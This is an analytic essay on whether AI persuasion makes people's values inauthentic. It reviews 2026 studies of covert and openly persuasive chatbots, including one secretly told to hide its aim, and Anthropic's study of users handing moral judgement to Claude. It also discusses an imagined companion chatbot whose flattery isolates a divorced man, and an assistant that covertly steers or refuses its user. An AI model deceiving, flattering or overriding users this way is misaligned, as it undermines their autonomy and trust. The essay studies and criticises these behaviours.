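Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a short conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study, and 19.7 points in another. Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue changed opinions most but added the fewest signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Someone who has always worried about child poverty and signs a petition about it has acted on her own value, whatever prompted her.

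### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

Persuasion by facts ought to be the easiest kind to defend. The participants sometimes changed their minds after reading and answering arguments, which is how people are supposed to do it. Their new opinions should apparently count as authentic under an origin test that distinguishes influences that engage reason from those that bypass it.

Whether this kind of persuasion makes values inauthentic depends on why more claims persuade more people, which nobody knows. The debating study offers three explanations. Each claim may add a little weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given listener. Or people may take the sheer number of claims as a sign that the case must be strong. Listeners are using their judgement if either of the first two explanations is right, but if the third is right,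 the model has impressed them by producing so many claims, and the content of those claims hardly matters.

The participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This fits all three explanations, since even a careful person can't weigh evidence correctly without a way to check it.

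A person who changes her mind because of false claims is in the same position as the patient whose surgeon lied about the risk of paralysis, and the remedy should be to tell her the truth. That is harder when she has heard 37 claims in fourteen minutes than when a surgeon has told her one lie. She probably can't list the claims a month later, so the false ones are hard to correct, and she may keep the conclusion after forgetting what it was based on.

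Even a model that made only true claims would resemble the political group whose seminars left out every fact that supported the other side. A barrister also leaves out facts, but we don't think she manipulates the jury, because the jurors know she is paid to argue for one side and they hear from her opponent afterwards.

### Does it matter that the purpose is hidden?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how knowing a chatbot's purpose affects how much it persuades people. They gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot and told them all that it came from a campaign promoting a policy. One group saw nothing more and moved 12.6 points. A second group also saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and moved 13.1 points. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position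 it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, and moved only 6.3 points.

The label was useless because participants already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. At least 98 per cent of every group could say so afterwards, whether or not they had seen a label.

The third group comes close to applying Christman's early test of whether a person would have resisted an influence if she had attended to it. The persuasive effect fell by about half when people could attend to the influence. The experiment can't show which individuals would have resisted, but it suggests that much of the usual effect depends on people not thinking about what the chatbot is trying to do.

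Pugh's objection to Christman applies here too, since these participants may have rejected good arguments only because they resented a chatbot instructed to hide its purpose. But the evidence mostly suggests scrutiny rather than resentment. They argued back more than the group that saw only the label, but they weren't significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label.

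A company could go further and hide the persuasion inside ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

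Eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a specific payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the hints (too small to tell apart from zero) and by 21 points with the conversation.

The secret version is the closest this research comes to implanting a view, and it had little effect. One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people who were supposed to receive the hints never got one. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it. People also noticed the hints to some extent, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

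This doesn't rule out concern about other kinds of hidden influence, because Velez and colleagues tested a single policy that people seldom talk about. A lonely man who uses a chatbot as a friend talks to it every evening about his family, his regrets and what he should do with his life, which gives it many chances to influence him.

### Opinions, judgements and values

Kanwal and Tran divide what people want into four layers, from top to bottom: immediate wants, practical goals, the commitments that make up someone's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. An opinion about basic income belongs mostly with the practical goals and, like the opinions in the feed experiments, can change while a person's values stay the same. Nearly all the persuasion experiments measured opinions of this kind.

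Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to change something deeper, people's moral values. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot that secretly pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating for acts they had first judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and was 6.8 at the follow-up. For acts they had first judged leniently, which only 26 people had, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7.

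Strikingly, these changes did not fade, but the study is weaker than its title suggests. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them a second time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The comparison scenarios, which people discussed with a neutral chatbot, started near the middle on average, so they would not show much drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, though with so few participants it would be good to repeat the experiment. They also infer that participants were unaware of the influence because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which is weaker evidence than asking them would be.

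A person who becomes half a point more forgiving of a nepotistic manager has not necessarily changed her values. She may value fairness as much as before but have thought of an excuse for him.

### Asking a chatbot what is right

Researchers can't easily spend years changing someone's values in an experiment, but they can study how people already use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

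They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are out of line with her values. Because transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgements, they looked for users who handed moral questions over to the chatbot. They rated the potential as mild if a user occasionally asked for the chatbot's opinion, and severe if the user systematically left moral judgement to it, writing things like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

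Only AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed plainly irrelevant ones, such as requests for help with code, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one.

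Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements, and about 1 in 70 had mild potential. Severe potential was more common for distorted beliefs (1 in 1,300) and less common for distorted actions (1 in 6,000). Rates were much higher when people talked about relationships, where about 8 per cent of conversations had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. In most of these cases, users sought a verdict, asking whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The chatbot called the partner "toxic" or told them to leave, and users rarely pushed back.

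In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got higher approval than average. Approval was below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. But the researchers identified these cases mainly by the user's expressions of regret, so low approval is unsurprising. Users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave high ratings.

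The study relies on more than one test of authenticity. Sharma and colleagues describe values as something each person must discover for herself, and suppose that people can directly sense what matters to them. This is an identity test based on self-discovery. But in the transcripts they look at who made the judgement, which is closer to an origin test, and they treat regret, which is a failure of endorsement, as confirmation.

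Leaving a moral question to somebody else doesn't necessarily make a person's values inauthentic. A Jehovah's Witness who follows her church's ruling on blood does this, as does a Catholic who follows her priest's advice. Sharma and colleagues would give either case a high severity score if a chatbot took the place of the church or the priest. Yet either woman may have thought hard about whom to trust, and may never regret it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not disempowering in itself, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. Their figures therefore count occasions when someone's values might have been displaced. They found no confirmed case of a displaced value judgement in the 1.5 million conversations, but a person whose values had really changed would have no reason to complain.

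### Ruth and Owen

Ruth has eaten meat all her life. One evening she asks a chatbot for the strongest case against eating meat, and they argue for two hours. She gives up meat the following week. A year later she still doesn't eat it, and she spends her Saturdays collecting signatures against battery farming.

Owen is fifty-two and recently divorced. Every night for eight months, he has talked to a chatbot that plays the part of a friend. It remembers what he tells it and takes his side. When he complained about his brother, it agreed that the brother was selfish. He has come to believe that needing other people is a weakness and that self-reliance matters more than anything. He used to cook for his brother's family on Sundays, but he hasn't seen them since the spring.

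Ruth's new value does well on all four tests. She asked for a one-sided case and knew she was getting one, so she would have no reason to resist the process if she attended to it. She can judge the result by her old dislike of cruelty, which the chatbot didn't give her. Most opinions people get from such conversations fade within months, but hers has lasted a year and become part of how she lives.

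The main reason to doubt Ruth's new values is that the chatbot may have got several of its figures wrong, in which case she changed her life partly by mistake. If so, someone should tell her and leave the decision to her. She may go back to eating lamb, or she may find that the figures no longer matter much to her, just as the truth about her grandmother didn't matter much to the doctor who learned after twenty years that her grandmother had never been an army surgeon.

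Owen's case is harder to assess, because nobody persuaded him of anything. His companion agreed with him, he took its agreement as support, and the next night he went a little further. It didn't argue that self-reliance is the highest good, and it may never have lied to him. Sharma and colleagues found this cycle of validation and elaboration mostly where users were building up false beliefs, and less where they asked for moral verdicts, but Owen's case involves both. His new outlook rests on an opinion about his brother that he thinks somebody else has checked.

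That lets us apply Colburn's idea that a covert influence is one that couldn't survive discovery. Suppose Owen learns that his companion would have been just as warm if he had come home one Sunday and praised his brother. Its agreement was therefore no evidence about the brother. If Owen's outlook doesn't survive this discovery, it was never based on his own judgement in the way he supposed. If he is unbothered and says he has found out that he likes being alone, the outlook may be his own after all.

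He would endorse his outlook today, and eight months is a fair length of time, but he has never been without the companion long enough to show whether the outlook depends on it. Two weeks without the companion would provide some test, though he might spend them missing his only confidant and reach no conclusion about self-reliance. His outlook fits badly with the man he was when he cooked on Sundays. But divorce changes people too, and a bitter friend at the pub could have led him to the same outlook.

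### Rules for the chatbot

If someone should intervene in Owen's case, the obvious place to start is the companion, because any rule about what companies may build leaves Owen free to think what he likes about his brother.

The European Union's AI Act includes a ban of this kind, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5 prohibits an AI system if it meets several conditions together:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
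- its aim or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- it leads someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken;
- that decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator can apply these conditions without deciding whether anyone's values are their own. She needs to know what the system does, what people did as a result and how much harm followed. But the ban misses a lot. It clearly doesn't cover Ruth's chatbot, and it probably doesn't cover Owen's companion, because the companion's makers could say that friendliness is not a manipulative technique and that a man who stops visiting his brother has suffered no significant harm. The condition about what a person would otherwise have decided also brings back the question of whether they would hold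 a value without the influence, which courts would find at least as hard to answer as philosophers do.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the same Act has required companies to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that this will change very little for chatbots. They would also require companies to disclose what the system is trying to persuade people of. Because a company could lie about this, they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for a change. Both ideas suit chatbots used in campaigns better than companion chatbots. Owen's companion has no position to disclose, other than that its makers want him to keep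 coming back.

Developers have also written rules for their own models. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counted selective emphasis as steering. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic ruled out influence that bypasses a person's rational agency, but accepted that people may rely on the model in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so it is fine for her to rely on the model to write it.

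This last rule is an endorsement test, and it has the usual weakness of such tests. Owen would probably say that he endorses his reliance on the companion, and the model would have to predict from his messages alone whether he would still endorse it on reflection.

### An assistant that overrules its user

To put things right, the companion's makers could stop it from judging people it has never met, so that it asks Owen what happened on Sunday instead of telling him that his brother is selfish. This change could succeed even if Owen kept avoiding his brother, because its purpose, like that of the court orders against the son in *DL*, is to remove an influence.

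Or they could have the companion judge that Owen's wish to be alone isn't really his, and try to persuade him until he calls his brother. It might bring up happy memories at well-chosen moments, or find reasons not to help him write a letter breaking off contact. This would be paternalism, and also manipulation if Owen didn't know about it. It would succeed only if his values changed. The companion would also be judging the authenticity of wishes that its own flattery helped to form, as if the dean had appointed himself to judge which of Beth's values were hers.

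Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own value judgements for hers, even if its intentions are good.

It would also make many mistakes. At Anthropic's rate, 10 in 21,000 conversations have severe potential for distorted value judgements. An assistant that spotted 80 per cent of these and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others would be very good, but it would still flag about 210 conversations incorrectly and only 8 correctly. About 96 per cent of the users it set out to correct would not have needed it. Even the 8 would only be people who had left a moral question to a chatbot, and some of them, like the Catholic with her priest, would have done so deliberately.

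An assistant can take a middle course by telling Owen once, openly, that it has heard only his side of the story and that it tends to agree with people. This gives him a reason to weigh and leaves the decision with him. If he had asked it in January to speak up whenever he began to shut people out, it could fairly say more, because it would be doing what he wanted.

If he then asks for help with the letter to his brother and the assistant declines, he can still write it himself, so the refusal is a much smaller intervention than forcing a feeding tube on someone. But Owen has told nobody else about any of this, and he might reasonably want to know why the assistant that agreed with him in March won't help him in November.
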